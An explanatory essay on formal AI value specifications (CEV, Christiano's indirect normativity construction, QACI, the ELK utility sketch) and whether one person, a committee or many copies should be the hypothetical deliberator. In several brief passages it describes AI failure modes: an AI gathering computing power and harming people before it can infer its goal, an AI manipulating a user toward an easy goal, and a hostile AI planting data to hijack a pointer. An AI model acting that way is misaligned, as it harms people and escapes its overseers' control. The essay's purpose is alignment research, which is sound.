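# One person or a group: who should deliberate inside a formal specification of an AI's values

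## What it means to write a human deliberator into an AI's goal

An AI that pursues goals needs a definition of its goal, and if the AI is very capable, pursuing that definition to the letter must not end badly. A formal definition of the goal is called a value specification. Since 2004 several researchers have proposed specifying the goal indirectly, by having the AI pursue whatever a particular human or group of humans would conclude after long reflection under ideal conditions. The reflection is hypothetical, so nobody has to carry it out, but the specification defines it precisely enough for a machine to reason about. A person whose idealized reflection determines the goal is called a deliberator, and all the deliberators in a specification make up its deliberating body.

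The deliberating body might be a single trusted person, a small committee of people who differ from one another, or many copies of one person. The designer's choice affects how likely the conclusion is to be right and whether anyone else has reason to accept it.

### Why not list the values?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) argues against the obvious alternative, which is to write the values down directly. Suppose that human values are a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + ..., with hundreds of terms because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. A designer who transfers only the first ten to a machine has built one that gives no weight to the rest. It might keep everyone safe from harm but take away their liberty, because liberty was not among the ten.

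A complete list of values could still be wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of ancient Greeks who program a superintelligence to promote glorious deaths in battle. They would have been sincere, and later generations would have had to live with the result. Designers today have no guarantee that their own list would be better.

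The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "indirect normativity" for the indirect approach. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that people may not know what they truly want or what is morally right, so they should "delegate some of the cognitive work" of choosing values instead of relying on their current guess. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of defining values by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

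Indirect normativity extends a familiar idea about helping people. In an example of Yudkowsky's, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has respected Fred's decision but failed to give him what he wanted. Indirect normativity applies the same reasoning when what Fred lacks is a lifetime of thought instead of one fact, and this raises problems. Yudkowsky speaks of the "distance" of an extrapolation. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained, while at long distance the present Fred would find his own supposed wishes incomprehensible. Different ways of idealizing him could also favour different sides of his character, so whoever chooses the ideal conditions is already building in some values.

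### Christiano's construction: a brain, a computer and a number

The idea had no mathematical form for years, until Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, supplied one in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He presented it as, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He also wanted people facing a possible catastrophe to be able to leave the philosophy to someone with more time, even someone hypothetical, and concentrate on surviving.

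H, one of the construction's three parts, is a mathematical model of one human brain. The designers collect data on a real person, such as brain scans or a record of how the person responds to what they see, and define H as the simplest model that reproduces those data. No computer could finish the brute-force search needed to find this model, but the definition still works because it only has to single out one mathematical object.

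T is an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory. It could be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, or a formal description of the programming language Python. The hypothetical person sits at a terminal connected to T and can run any program on it.

U is a number, say between 0 and 1, that the person submits at the end of an exchange with the computer. If x₁ is the first thing on the screen, the person types y₁ = H(x₁), the computer responds with x₂ = T(y₁), the person types y₂ = H(x₁, x₂), and so on for as long as the person likes. The AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

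The AI is given a single number instead of a set of instructions, and T links that number to the AI's conduct. With unlimited computing power, the person can simulate a world that contains the AI, watch what the AI does there and choose the number accordingly. An AI that understands this, and that treats its own decisions as determining what its simulated copy does, has a reason to behave in ways the person would reward. The person can also reward the AI for replacing itself with a better-designed system.

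Small details of the definition matter a lot. If the person starts a program that never halts, T never responds and U has no value. A general time limit would prevent this, but it would also remove the unlimited computation that makes the setting ideal. Christiano's compromise was to limit programs in everyday use to, say, a million years, and give the person a separate way to run longer ones deliberately.

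No physical machine could calculate U, but the AI does not need to. It can act on beliefs about U, as people routinely do with quantities they cannot compute. Christiano gave the example that an AI that can follow any reasoning humans can follow would expect the hypothetical person to disapprove of torturing people, so it would avoid torture even if it knew almost nothing else about U. Tamsin Leake, whose own proposal relies on the same point, compares this to guessing what an acquaintance is thinking about. One can make a decent guess even though the answer depends, in principle, on the whole history of the universe up to that moment.

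The weak spot is the assumption that the AI can reason about the definition as well as its designers can. The designers know that H is a person, whereas the AI starts with a formula and a mass of brain data. Suppose the designers had replaced the data with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and had defined H through a search for the data that match it. The formula would still pick out the same person, and anyone who knew its origin would still be sure that torture scores badly, but an AI that had only the formula could not work this out. Christiano responded to doubts about the AI's insight by saying that it could draw on humans, who are good at predicting one another, either by imitating their reasoning or by asking them. But the AI must first realize that the formula concerns a human, and the humans it asks have no formal definition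 of torture to give it.

So the argument looks sound for a system that already understands people well, but shaky for one at an early stage. The early stage is also the dangerous one, because a system that cannot yet guess U has a motive to gather computing power until it can, perhaps harming the people U would turn out to protect.

### QACI: pointing at a person with a file

Every specification of this type needs a pointer, which picks out a particular human in the world. Christiano's pointer is a body of brain data. Leake, of the research organisation Orthogonal, designed a different pointer. Orthogonal wants to solve the alignment problem in two steps, first writing a formal goal that would lead to good worlds if pursued, then building an AI that takes such a goal as input. Its candidate goal is QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval.

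Before the AI starts, a program fills a very large file, several gigabytes in Leake's description, with random data and places it on the user's computer. The user opens the file and has a fixed interval of about a week to write a reply. The AI starts only after this interval. The content of the actual reply does not matter, because the AI's goal refers to the reply this user would have written if the file had held a question instead. The opening question simply asks for a good way of scoring the AI's possible actions.

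The random data locate the user rather than teach the AI about them. A random file of that size is so unlikely to occur anywhere else that "the place where this file is stored" identifies one computer at one moment, and therefore the person using it. The designers don't need a theory of what a human being is or where in the brain values reside.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, express this through pairs of programs. One program, f, splits a complete state of the world, ω, into the file b and everything else, τ, so that f(ω) = (b, τ). The other, g, puts the world back together, so that g(b′, τ) is the same world with a different file b′ in the same place. The formula gives more weight to simpler and faster pairs, which favours straightforward ways of reading a computer's memory over contrived ones. It then inserts the question, runs the altered world forward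 under the laws of physics, and searches for the reply nearest in time that bears a long digital signature. The signature prevents a chance string of data from passing for an answer.

An AI that could choose questions for a living person would have a motive to choose ones that pushed that person towards a goal that is easy to achieve. QACI protects the user from this because the interval is over before the AI exists and the designers have fixed the opening question. Christiano's construction has a subtler version of the problem, because the person at the terminal may simulate the AI and be influenced by the simulation. The natural precaution is for the deliberator to accept no input from the AI until it is safe to do so.

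A week is a short time to decide what a superintelligence should do, so the user may reply with a formula that calls the same interval again and passes notes to it.

A pointer can also pick out the wrong match. Leake distinguishes harmless errors, in which the search finds a matching pattern somewhere random in the universe, from hostile ones, in which another powerful AI plants matching data to capture the goal. Averaging over all the matches may leave the harmless errors with little influence. For the hostile ones, Leake mainly hopes that good bargaining rules and good decision theory will leave attackers with nothing to gain, but this remains an open problem in the proposal.

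### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the oldest of these proposals, has the largest deliberating body. Yudkowsky proposes that an AI do what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought better. In the 2004 version, the extrapolated humans also think faster, are closer to being the people they wish they were, and have "grown up farther together". The AI acts only where their wishes converge. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from an AI trying to turn them into paperclips, but people would not agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should provide the protection and leave the toppings alone. Coherence also depends on how strong and clear the wishes are. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Unlike the other two proposals, CEV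 describes a target without giving a formula. Yudkowsky calls the procedure for extrapolating a person's wishes "something complicated" and leaves its construction for later.

### Who deliberates, and whose values count

In CEV, all living humans both do the hypothetical thinking and hold the values that are meant to count. A specification can give these roles to different people, so one with a single deliberator need not serve only that person. The people whose values are meant to count form the extrapolation base, and they can outnumber the deliberators by billions.

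QACI shows how one person could deliberate on behalf of everyone. Leake thinks a reasonable user would probably ask that all people be able to reflect on their own values and choose among them, and that philosophy continue to work out how to resolve their conflicts. He does not expect such a user to spend the interval writing personal tastes into the goal, for instance by making everyone watch the most popular television programme of 2023. The user could even reply with an improved definition of CEV.

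In CEV, too, a being's interests can count whether or not anyone would want to rely on its conclusions. Arbital includes very young children in the base, on the ground that ignoring powerless living people would be unfair to them. But Yudkowsky points out that the aim of growing into an adult human belongs to a six-month-old's parents and genes, and may not be in the infant's mind at all. If an AI extrapolated that mind on its own terms, the result might not be any kind of human adult. Arbital leaves other mammals out of the base. The argument is that they could still be safe because the humans in the base can decide to protect them, and even a small minority with strong feelings might be enough to secure that protection.

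With a single deliberator, though, the wide base depends on what that person concludes. A deliberator whose considered values turned out to be partly selfish might direct the AI to look after the simulated deliberator instead of the people outside the simulation. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing the person well or by writing the wider base into the definition themselves, but the second option requires them to settle in advance some of the questions they wanted to delegate.

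### Where more than one mind can enter

Designers who want several minds can bring them in at three different places, and the effects are not the same.

The designers can include a group by writing a separate pointer to each person. Christiano's definition could include models of several brains, all with access to the same computer. QACI could send question files to several people and let their counterfactual selves exchange messages. This lets the designers decide exactly who takes part, but each additional pointer could also fail to identify the right person.

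A group can also form during the deliberation. The pointer picks out one person, who has unlimited computing power and uses it to create others to work with. The designers choose only this founder, and the rest of the group depends on the founder's judgement, including any blind spots about whom to invite. Yudkowsky includes other people in CEV from the start, for a reason that applies to any deliberator. People normally develop through contact with others, so an extrapolation of someone who made every decision "alone in a padded cell" would describe a person who was never going to exist.

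The last place is the output, where an aggregation rule combines the conclusions of several people who deliberated separately. Leake and Persson's formula already contains such a rule, called Compose. Each conclusion is a function u that assigns a score u(a) between 0 and 1 to every possible action a. In its simplest form, Compose takes the weighted average, Σ w(u) · u(a), where w(u) is the weight on each function. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would make it harder to increase one scoring function's influence through threats against the others. In QACI, the functions being combined come from different hypotheses about where the file is, so even a specification with a single user needs a way to combine answers. The same operation would work on the answers of several users.

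Where a group enters the specification determines whether its members can influence one another. People who deliberate together, rather than separately, can correct one another's mistakes or talk one another into new ones. They also need a way to finish deliberating.

Arguments about whom to choose usually consider three options. The first is a single person, who decides whether to involve anyone else. This is the simplest option to define, but one person still has conflicting desires, and the ideal conditions may change their relative strength. The second is a committee, a small group of different people whom the designers select by name or by some rule, and who may confer or work separately. The third is a parliament of copies, made up of many copies of one person. The copies start with the same memories and character, and differ only through what each one then reads, hears and thinks.

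These options overlap. A lone deliberator in a simulation could make a thousand duplicates and form a parliament of copies, or recreate a dozen respected colleagues and form a committee. The designers therefore choose how much of this to settle in advance and how much to leave to the deliberator.

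## The case for pointing at one person

Pointing at one person keeps the specification short. QACI needs one file on one computer, and Christiano's definition needs data on one brain. Five deliberators would need five pointers, and if each pointer had an independent 95% chance of finding the right person, all five would succeed only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The group's disadvantage is probably smaller than this, because pointers built by the same method will tend to succeed or fail together, and a group might still work with one wrong member. For a group, the designers would also have to define who reads whose messages, when discussion ends and what happens if the members disagree, whereas one person at a terminal only has to type a number.

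A single deliberator also makes manipulation easier to define. If someone sends the person a message, the designers can ask whether it moved her away from what she would have concluded alone. Members of a group are supposed to change one another's minds, so persuasion is harder to distinguish from manipulation. Christiano has made this point, though he added that ideal deliberation is probably better understood as a collective activity.

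Designers can also vet a single candidate closely, over years if necessary, which they cannot do for people whom the deliberator might create later. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, proposed similar vetting for whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. They wanted the people chosen for copying to score low on measures of malevolence, which covers traits such as sadism and callousness. However, an intelligent candidate who wanted to pass could fool any existing test. Supporting good causes doesn't rule out malevolence either, since people with these traits can have sincere moral convictions. Long acquaintance is better evidence than a questionnaire, but it mostly shows how someone behaves among people who can object, and the deliberator may have nobody to answer to.

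### Company for the person at the terminal

When Christiano presented his construction on the online forum LessWrong, one reader asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person is intelligent enough for the job. A village fool would presumably fail, but nobody knows how much intelligence is enough.

Another reader doubted that even a capable person would stay sane. Suppose a kidnapper locks you in a box for the rest of your life and makes you work out whether to cure Brad of cancer. You might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulated copy of you would feel the same.

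Christiano replied that this comparison leaves out the computer. With unlimited computing power, the person would probably first make an extremely pleasant place to work, then create a community to work alongside her. Its members could be emulations of her, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

The founder can therefore bring in a philosopher when the ethics gets hard, or a critic when she becomes too sure of herself, and the designers don't have to guess which kinds of expertise the problem needs. A third reader supported this approach, arguing that the deliberation is meant to do basic philosophical research that nobody yet knows how to do, so the designers should keep the starting arrangement simple and put their effort into safeguards.

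Some of the founder's options are harder than others, though. She can emulate herself because the specification already contains a model of her brain, but it has no such data about anyone else. If she builds colleagues from memory, they will reflect whatever she misunderstood about the originals. If she simulates whole worlds until suitable people turn up, she also simulates all the suffering in them, and one reader thought that no moral person would do it. A conscientious founder may therefore have fewer people to deliberate with than a ruthless one. The designers could supply data on a few dozen other people for her to use or ignore, but they would then need the extra pointers that a single deliberator was supposed to avoid.

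Another participant in the 2012 discussion pointed out that after creating the others, the founder would have to organize them into a productive society and stop their values from drifting, while keeping her own steady. This critic thought the task far too hard for one person.

The beginning looks like the most dangerous period, because the person deliberating has nobody to consult yet. One reader compared designing one's environment from scratch to taking an untested psychedelic drug, since each early choice changes the person who makes the next one. The same reader imagined someone who creates an attractive companion and then puts off the task indefinitely. Christiano accepted that the setting could change a person's values. For example, someone who realizes that she exists only in a hypothetical may change her mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

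She has as much time as she wants, so she could manage some of this by going slowly, for example by starting with one colleague instead of a society. She could also test each change on an isolated version of herself, restore the original after a while, and let the original read the record and decide whether to keep the change, as participants in a 2026 LessWrong discussion of self-modification suggested. Short trials would catch a change with an immediate and terrible side effect, but she would need long ones to catch slow drift, in which a thousand steps that each look reasonable turn her into a psychopath.

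The precaution of giving an earlier self a veto can also block moral progress. An ancient Roman would have found the abolition of slavery very strange, but would still have needed to leave that option open. The founder therefore needs to be good at governing both herself and others, and a person chosen for kindness or philosophical ability may not be.

### The 2021 revision

Nine years after his first definition, Christiano helped write a different one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies how to make an AI report truthfully what it knows, and sketches how a solution could be used to define a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. In this version, the person starts by judging only what happens to her over the next 24 hours, which she can understand, and she no longer has an unlimited computer.

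She also chooses whom to trust with later judgements. By default she delegates to a near-future version of herself, but she can pick someone else, perhaps because she is about to die or because another person would decide more wisely. Formally, she picks her favourite probability distribution over possible delegates from those the AI is considering. Her delegates choose their own delegates in the same way, and this continues for many steps. People far along the chain will have learned enough to evaluate the distant future, and the AI uses their opinions to evaluate what it does now.

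Christiano said he made the change mainly because he worried that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about the 2012 formula. The new definition relies on questions about ordinary people and the futures the AI might bring about, which such an AI should find easier. To a lesser extent, he also worried that hypothetical people in very unfamiliar circumstances might reach bad conclusions. He wrote that, ideally, nobody in the chain would ever realize that they were one of the people responsible for working out the utility function.

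In this version, the deliberator lives in the real world under the AI's protection. She can argue with friends and read books that other people wrote, so she doesn't need to construct a society. But the chain still begins with one person choosing a delegate. If she trusts the wrong people, or becomes someone she should not have trusted, the definition includes no one else at the start who could correct her.

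Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe how deliberation could go wrong without anyone intending harm. Suppose that a small change in the air people breathe drove them crazy, so slowly that an observer could not tell when it happened. An AI that compared many possible atmospheres would find that people went crazy in most of them, and might conclude that going crazy was the correct result of deliberation. They propose presuming in favour of the conclusion people reach across many situations, but dropping that presumption when one situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. They apply this to groups as well as to individuals. The 2012 setting looks poor by that standard, because a lone person with an infinite computer is very far from those conditions.

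The revision also gives a selfish delegate a reason to keep quiet after discovering that something went wrong earlier in the chain. Reporting it could lead the AI to bring about a different future, in which that delegate would never exist. Christiano acknowledged that he saw no clear way to handle this problem.

### How bad could one person's considered values be?

Both versions depend heavily on what the first person turns out to value. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks people overestimate the danger this poses. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) deliberately chose a hard case and asked what Putin would do with the world if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to hold on to power, and could make himself smarter and wiser. Habryka compared the outcome with an empty universe and with one shaped by a non-human mind, such as a current language model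 left to itself. Habryka would still prefer his own values to Putin's, and still wants broad representation in any process of this kind.

Habryka's main argument is that rulers do much of what looks evil in order to stay in power. A dictator buys off cronies and crushes rivals because he would otherwise be replaced, and that reason disappears once nobody can replace him. The process of gaining power also selects mostly for competence. Habryka guessed that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, which would mean that hundreds of millions of people are worse than him. Even such a man has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty that he shares with most humans.

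Habryka then considered how a future under such a ruler might still fill up with suffering. He expects that the ideal way to produce anything a ruler might want would not create suffering as a by-product, as factory farming does, because it would not involve minds. The ideal cow for producing meat, for example, is a mindless pile of muscle and fat cells. If some suffering did remain, he thinks a very small amount of concern could remove it. Revenge is a harder case, since a ruler who hates Bob might have him tortured for eternity. Habryka agrees this would be very bad, but he thinks creating trillions of copies of Bob to torture would require a much stranger motive.

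Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, replied to Habryka that Putin in control of such an AI would be worse in expectation than human extinction. Some people enjoy terrorizing others and get something from it that admiration does not give them. Some religious zealots, or people who hate a particular group, may feel that a just world requires the right people to be in pain. The suffering in their ideal worlds would be intentional, so more efficient engineering would not remove it.

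Ruthenis also used Habryka's argument about scale against him. If a selfish ruler's cruelty does not grow with the resources available, his generosity may not grow either. He might store most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court that lives and dies at his whim, producing about as much terror as flourishing. Habryka answered that nearly everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, and that this alone would eventually fill the cosmos. His answer is reasonably convincing for a ruler who cares about descendants for their own sake, but less so for one who wants heirs mainly as an audience.

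A critic who responded in May 2026 disputed how rare the bad cases are, and guessed that between 5% and 50% of people would go on hurting others even when completely secure, and that such people are more common in positions of power. Some others would do enormous damage out of conviction. For example, someone who believes death gives life its meaning might make everyone mortal forever.

Others in that discussion thought the range much too high. One participant put the share of people who would want large-scale suffering after reflection below 5%, because the world would otherwise look very different. Another guessed that around 1% of people have more sadism than empathy when under no pressure. Because such people seek power more often, this participant put the risk of an all-powerful ruler of that kind at about 10%. The same participant had also looked at hereditary rulers who lived fairly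 sheltered lives, and judged that about half governed well while the rest favoured the nobles around them.

All of these numbers are guesses, and nobody can yet observe what a person would want after a thousand years of thought. The nearest data come from a survey of more than 37,000 people, in which nearly 17% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Many of them may have had one particular enemy in mind, which is closer to the case of Bob than to a universe of torture. Althaus and Baumann think that slight sadistic tendencies are common but that few people would enjoy watching torture. So the survey is compatible with the 1% guess, but it is also a reason not to rely on that guess.

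Designers are at least in a better position than a world that has to accept whoever wins a struggle for power. If the 1% estimate is right, a person chosen at random has a 1% chance of having more sadism than empathy. Careful vetting ought to reduce that risk, provided the designers don't just pick the person who most wants the job. Relying on reflection to remove the remaining risk seems unwise. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, David Althaus notes that some people with malevolent traits would change them if they could, while others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness. He also quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked. A candidate could hold that belief without being sadistic, so a test for sadism would miss it.

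### People who would not reflect

All of this assumes the person reflects. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter on Habryka's essay, was more worried that Putin would not reflect well at all. People dislike changing their minds, and they may not listen to an AI whose advice is strange, contradicts their convictions or implies that they are bad. Another commenter thought this was true of many people, including plenty in Britain, the United States and Switzerland who have no interest in examining their values.

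Habryka found stagnation hard to imagine over such long periods, because Putin understands the use of intelligence and information, probably doesn't want to die, and would have centuries or millennia to improve himself as gradually as he liked. But a person can become far more intelligent and better informed without ever questioning their goals. As one reply put it, locking in one's current values is rational according to those values.

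A formal specification makes this problem somewhat smaller, because the designers can set the conditions and choose someone with a record of changing her mind. But they cannot make her think: in Christiano's 2012 construction the person may submit a number in the first minute, and a QACI user may spend the week on a careless formula. A commenter on Habryka's essay argued that a person's present moral conduct probably matters less as a criterion than an ordinary psychology, free of severe trauma and extreme spiritual commitments. That seems plausible for avoiding disasters, but it does not identify people who reflect well, since most people with an ordinary psychology have never tried to work out their values from the beginning.

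### Conflict within one person

Even a willing and thoughtful person might reach different conclusions depending on the order of events. The critic who wrote in May 2026 imagined Hitler receiving perfect knowledge and perfect control over his own mind. If the knowledge comes first, he learns that the Jews did not cause the things he blamed on them, and he loses his reasons for hating them. If the self-control comes first, he may make the hatred permanent before he learns the facts. Giving people knowledge first doesn't clearly solve this, because knowledge does little for someone whose reasoning is biased, and improving their reasoning already changes their mind.

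The same thing happens with harmless values. Someone who likes the feeling of heat in her mouth may never have noticed that temperature and spice both produce it. Once she learns this, she could decide that she values hot food, spicy food, both or neither, and any of these would be consistent with what she wanted before. Similarly, a person who dislikes beer has no particular reason to acquire the taste, but she would have no reason to regret acquiring it, so she could settle permanently on either liking or disliking it.

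Yudkowsky anticipated these cases in 2004. He used "spread" for the range of things a person's extrapolated wishes might turn out to be, and "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. People still disagree about whether the "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition applies to a single person. One commenter on Habryka's essay argued that it refers only to combining the wishes of many people, because extrapolation resolves an individual's conflicts by asking her how she would like to resolve them. Another cited a 2008 remark by Yudkowsky that the word is mainly, but not only, about combining people's wishes.

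Asking her is natural, but her answer would depend on her history, so somebody has to decide which version of her to ask. The designers could take a weighted average of the answers, as Compose does in QACI, but they would have to justify the weights just as they would for different people. Christiano would let deliberation continue until it has converged adequately. This works if the different paths converge on the same answer, but each may converge on a different one, and then the result depends on which path she took.

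Choosing one person therefore still leaves the designers with some problems of disagreement, but she can act without a formal rule for resolving them. Someone torn between two views of what matters can still type a number, just as people make decisions in that condition every day. The number might reflect a considered compromise between the two views, or only the view that was stronger when she stopped, and the AI would act on it either way.

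## The case for a small committee of different people

Members of a committee have company and can consult each other from the start, whereas a lone founder would have nobody to consult and would have to rebuild colleagues from memory. An economist with her own pointer knows things the other members don't, and she can tell them which of their assumptions are silly.

Colleagues also notice problems that a member can't see in herself. If she has drifted into a monstrous view, she may still find it reasonable, but a colleague who hasn't drifted with her has a decent chance of finding it horrifying. It is easier to notice that a member has stopped sleeping or can talk only about her pet theory, and the others can then send her away for a month and continue without her.

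A committee also makes the outcome depend less on one person's character. *A world of competing human emulations*, an essay on LessWrong about a future of uploads (people whose brains run as software), argues that if some uploads turn out to be evil sociopaths, the rest will have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now. Suppose that 1% of candidates have more sadism than empathy, as one commenter on Habryka's essay guessed, and that the designers pick five people without detecting any of them. The chance that at least one such person gets in is about 5%, compared with 1% for a single deliberator. But the chance that such people form a majority is only about one in 100,000, so a committee is much less likely than a single deliberator to put them in control, provided that the other members can restrain a bad colleague.

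Vetting may not keep such people out. In an online discussion of QACI, one participant was reassured that the obvious candidates are alignment researchers, who tend to enter the field because they care about everyone. Another answered that people could have said the same of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who gave heavily to charitable causes before a jury convicted him of fraud. The first participant replied that an AI pursuing Bankman-Fried's considered values would be fairly acceptable, and was 60% confident that almost everyone would converge on nearly the same values if they were rational enough.

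Much of the case for a committee depends on whether nearly everyone would converge on the same answer. If they would, one careful person will reach the right answer and the other members mostly add expense. But 60% confidence in convergence leaves a 40% chance that it matters a great deal who deliberates, and nobody could reverse the decision afterwards.

The sceptic in that exchange would not rely even on their own extrapolated values. A person given control of the universe may come to want different things than they would in a normal society. The young, idealistic Mao, for example, should not have trusted the man he became. A committee seems to address this worry better than vetting does, because each member still lives among people who can object.

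### Who has proposed a committee

Most proposals for a committee are only a sentence or two long. One LessWrong commenter, listing ways to get from human minds to a usable set of values, suggested that an AI could upload some subset of humans, have them reason through their own preferences for a million subjective years, and then do something with the resulting judgements. The commenter warned that the idea might be incoherent, and did not specify who would be uploaded or how their judgements would be combined. The million years does provide a stopping point. Reflection need never reach a conclusion, as another writer on these schemes observed, so a committee without a deadline might never report.

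A participant in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's construction described a version that uses a research team. The designers would define a program containing the uploaded team, then build an AI whose goal is to hand control of the world to whatever that program has become after a fixed number of steps. They would need to know how to make an AI hand over control, but could leave the rest of the problem to the team. The participant acknowledged a large drawback, that nothing in the AI's goal would protect the people outside until the team finished, and the AI might destroy their world while gathering the resources to run the program.

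A critic in the same discussion likened the general approach to building a city on the moon and giving its inhabitants the job of solving global warming. That is a fair complaint about any plan that has to assemble the team in reality. It has less force against a value specification, because the AI only has to reason about what the team would conclude, although an AI that reasons badly might decide to assemble the team anyway.

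A reader of Leake's proposal thought that having the whole alignment community answer QACI's question over six months would be more likely to work than having one person do it in a few hours, although it would make other problems worse. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the number of people and the amount of time. One person would also do better with six months than with a few hours, and QACI already lets a single user string together as many weeks as she likes by passing notes to herself. Any advantage of a group therefore has to come from what its members know and what they notice about one another.

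The sceptic who brought up Bankman-Fried had a more ambitious plan. Researchers would first develop better rules and mechanisms for discussion, then design a social process that most people could justifiably trust, and then give the AI a pointer to that process. No one person's private reflection, which might be mistaken or selfish, would determine the outcome. On this view, recruiting five sensible people is the easy part, and the designers should spend most of their effort on how those people interact.

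### How many people, and which ones?

A committee needs at least three members to be useful. When two people disagree, they learn that at least one of them is wrong but not which, whereas in a group of three, two can overrule a third whose judgment has gone wrong. A committee of five or seven can also lose some members and still function. If the group is much larger, the designers can't get to know every candidate over years, which is the main advantage of a small group, and the members can't know one another well enough to tell when somebody has changed.

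Choosing members for their expertise, the obvious approach, can introduce an unintended bias. In a LessWrong discussion about uploading selected people first, one participant pointed out that philosophical competence goes together with atheism, so a group chosen for competence would contain far more atheists than humanity does. This would be a bias if the two go together only because of who tends to study philosophy, but not if good reasoning leads people to atheism because atheism is true. The designers can't tell which it is without answering a question they wanted the committee to answer.

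Random selection avoids this and also prevents ambitious people from campaigning for a seat. But five people are a tiny sample, so a moral outlook that a tenth of humanity holds would be missing from a random five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Most people also have little practice in this kind of thinking, though that matters less if they have a million years to learn.

The designers could instead choose people because they disagree, such as a utilitarian, a devout Catholic and someone who thinks moral theories are a mistake. The main purpose would be to catch errors. The extrapolation base can be wider than the committee, so not every group in the base needs a member on the committee. But the committee needs someone who will object when an argument rests on an assumption the others have never questioned.

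Even a varied committee may be narrower than it looks, since five people of different religions might all have gone to university in the same decade. One LessWrong writer, considering how to turn a large amount of computing power into philosophical progress, proposed simulating diverse civilizations, so that they would not all make the same mistakes, and comparing their conclusions. Those civilizations would differ from one another far more than the members of any committee of living people.

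A sensible compromise would be to vet a large pool of candidates and draw members from it by lot, with places reserved for people who differ in a few major ways in outlook. The designers would still choose which differences count, but they could not easily fill the committee with their friends.

### One room or several?

Members who share a setting can correct one another immediately and ask what a puzzling remark meant. They can also build enough trust to admit mistakes. In one proposal for a simulated research team, the uploads would work in a shared programming environment or a full three-dimensional world.

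The danger is that anything that goes wrong in a shared setting affects everyone in it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined air that drives people crazy too slowly for anyone to notice. Five people in one room would all breathe it, and each would think the other four were normal. Discussion can have a similar effect if a confident member wins over the rest. People who deliberate separately and combine their conclusions only at the end will at least discover that they disagree, but by then they may have no chance to find out why.

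The designers could also combine the two arrangements. The proposal for a simulated research team includes the option of having other people, a level above the team, check that everything is going well, with the power to abort the work or change the plan. These observers would need to stay out of the team's discussions, or they would gradually become part of the team.

How much the members can share also depends on the type of specification. In Christiano's construction, several brain models could work at the same computer for as long as they liked. A committee is harder to include in QACI, whose pointer finds a file on a computer. The easiest way is to have all the members sit around that computer for the week. If the designers instead give each member a separate file, the members never meet, because the formula replaces one file at a time. In the altered world where the economist receives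 a question, the philosopher's file still holds random data, and she doesn't know that anything is happening.

Members with separate files can still correspond, because one reply can call another interval. The philosopher could receive the economist's draft as a question, then send back objections in the same way. In *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, Leake describes a large network of such intervals for a single user. If she fails to return a coherent answer in one interval, she can notice this in later ones and continue from the answers of its peer intervals. Putting different people at different points of the network would turn it into a committee whose members work mostly apart.

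This would be a strange way to know a colleague, though, because each interval begins at the same moment in the recipient's life. She remembers nothing of the earlier rounds and has only the notes in the file. A gigabyte holds about a billion letters, which is plenty of room for arguments. But the philosopher would read the economist's reasoning for the first time in every round, and she would have to trust that nobody had altered the notes.

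### What several pointers cost

A committee of five can be built to work as long as a majority of its members are correct. If each pointer has a 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least three succeed is about 99.9% (77.4% for exactly five, 20.4% for exactly four and 2.1% for exactly three), so five pointers are much safer than one under this rule. The 77% chance that all five succeed matters only if the specification needs every member.

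| Members | Every pointer is right | A majority of pointers are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 77% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 70% | 99.98% |

The majority figures assume that the pointers fail independently, but pointers built alike will not. Leake adjusts the QACI formula to favor finding the question and the answer by similar means, for example by using the same account of how computers on Earth store data and changing only the computer, the place in memory and the time. Extending this to five users would be natural and would probably make each pointer more reliable, but a mistake in the shared account could then misdirect all five.

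If half of each pointer's 5% risk comes from a flaw in the method that would affect everyone at once, the chance of getting at least three correct members out of five falls to about 97.5%, and adding more people cannot raise it further. The committee still halves the risk. Designers could do better by using different kinds of pointer, such as files for some members and brain data for others, but this would make the definition longer, with more places for a mistake.

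The figures also hold only if the committee can tolerate members who are missing or wrong. Missing members are easier to handle, because QACI's formula skips any reply that does not make sense as mathematics of the required type. A wrong pointer, however, may produce a well-formed answer from the wrong source, and at worst that answer was planted by another AI. The chance that at least one of five independent pointers is wrong is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single pointer. If any member could block the result, the committee would therefore be much more fragile than one person. The aggregation rule has to limit what each member can do alone, but this also limits an honest member who has seen something the others missed.

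Leake worried that errors might accumulate if the formula searched for the user again for every new interval, so Leake's formula passes along the location it has already found. A formula for a committee could likewise find each member once, at the start, and pass all their locations to every later interval.

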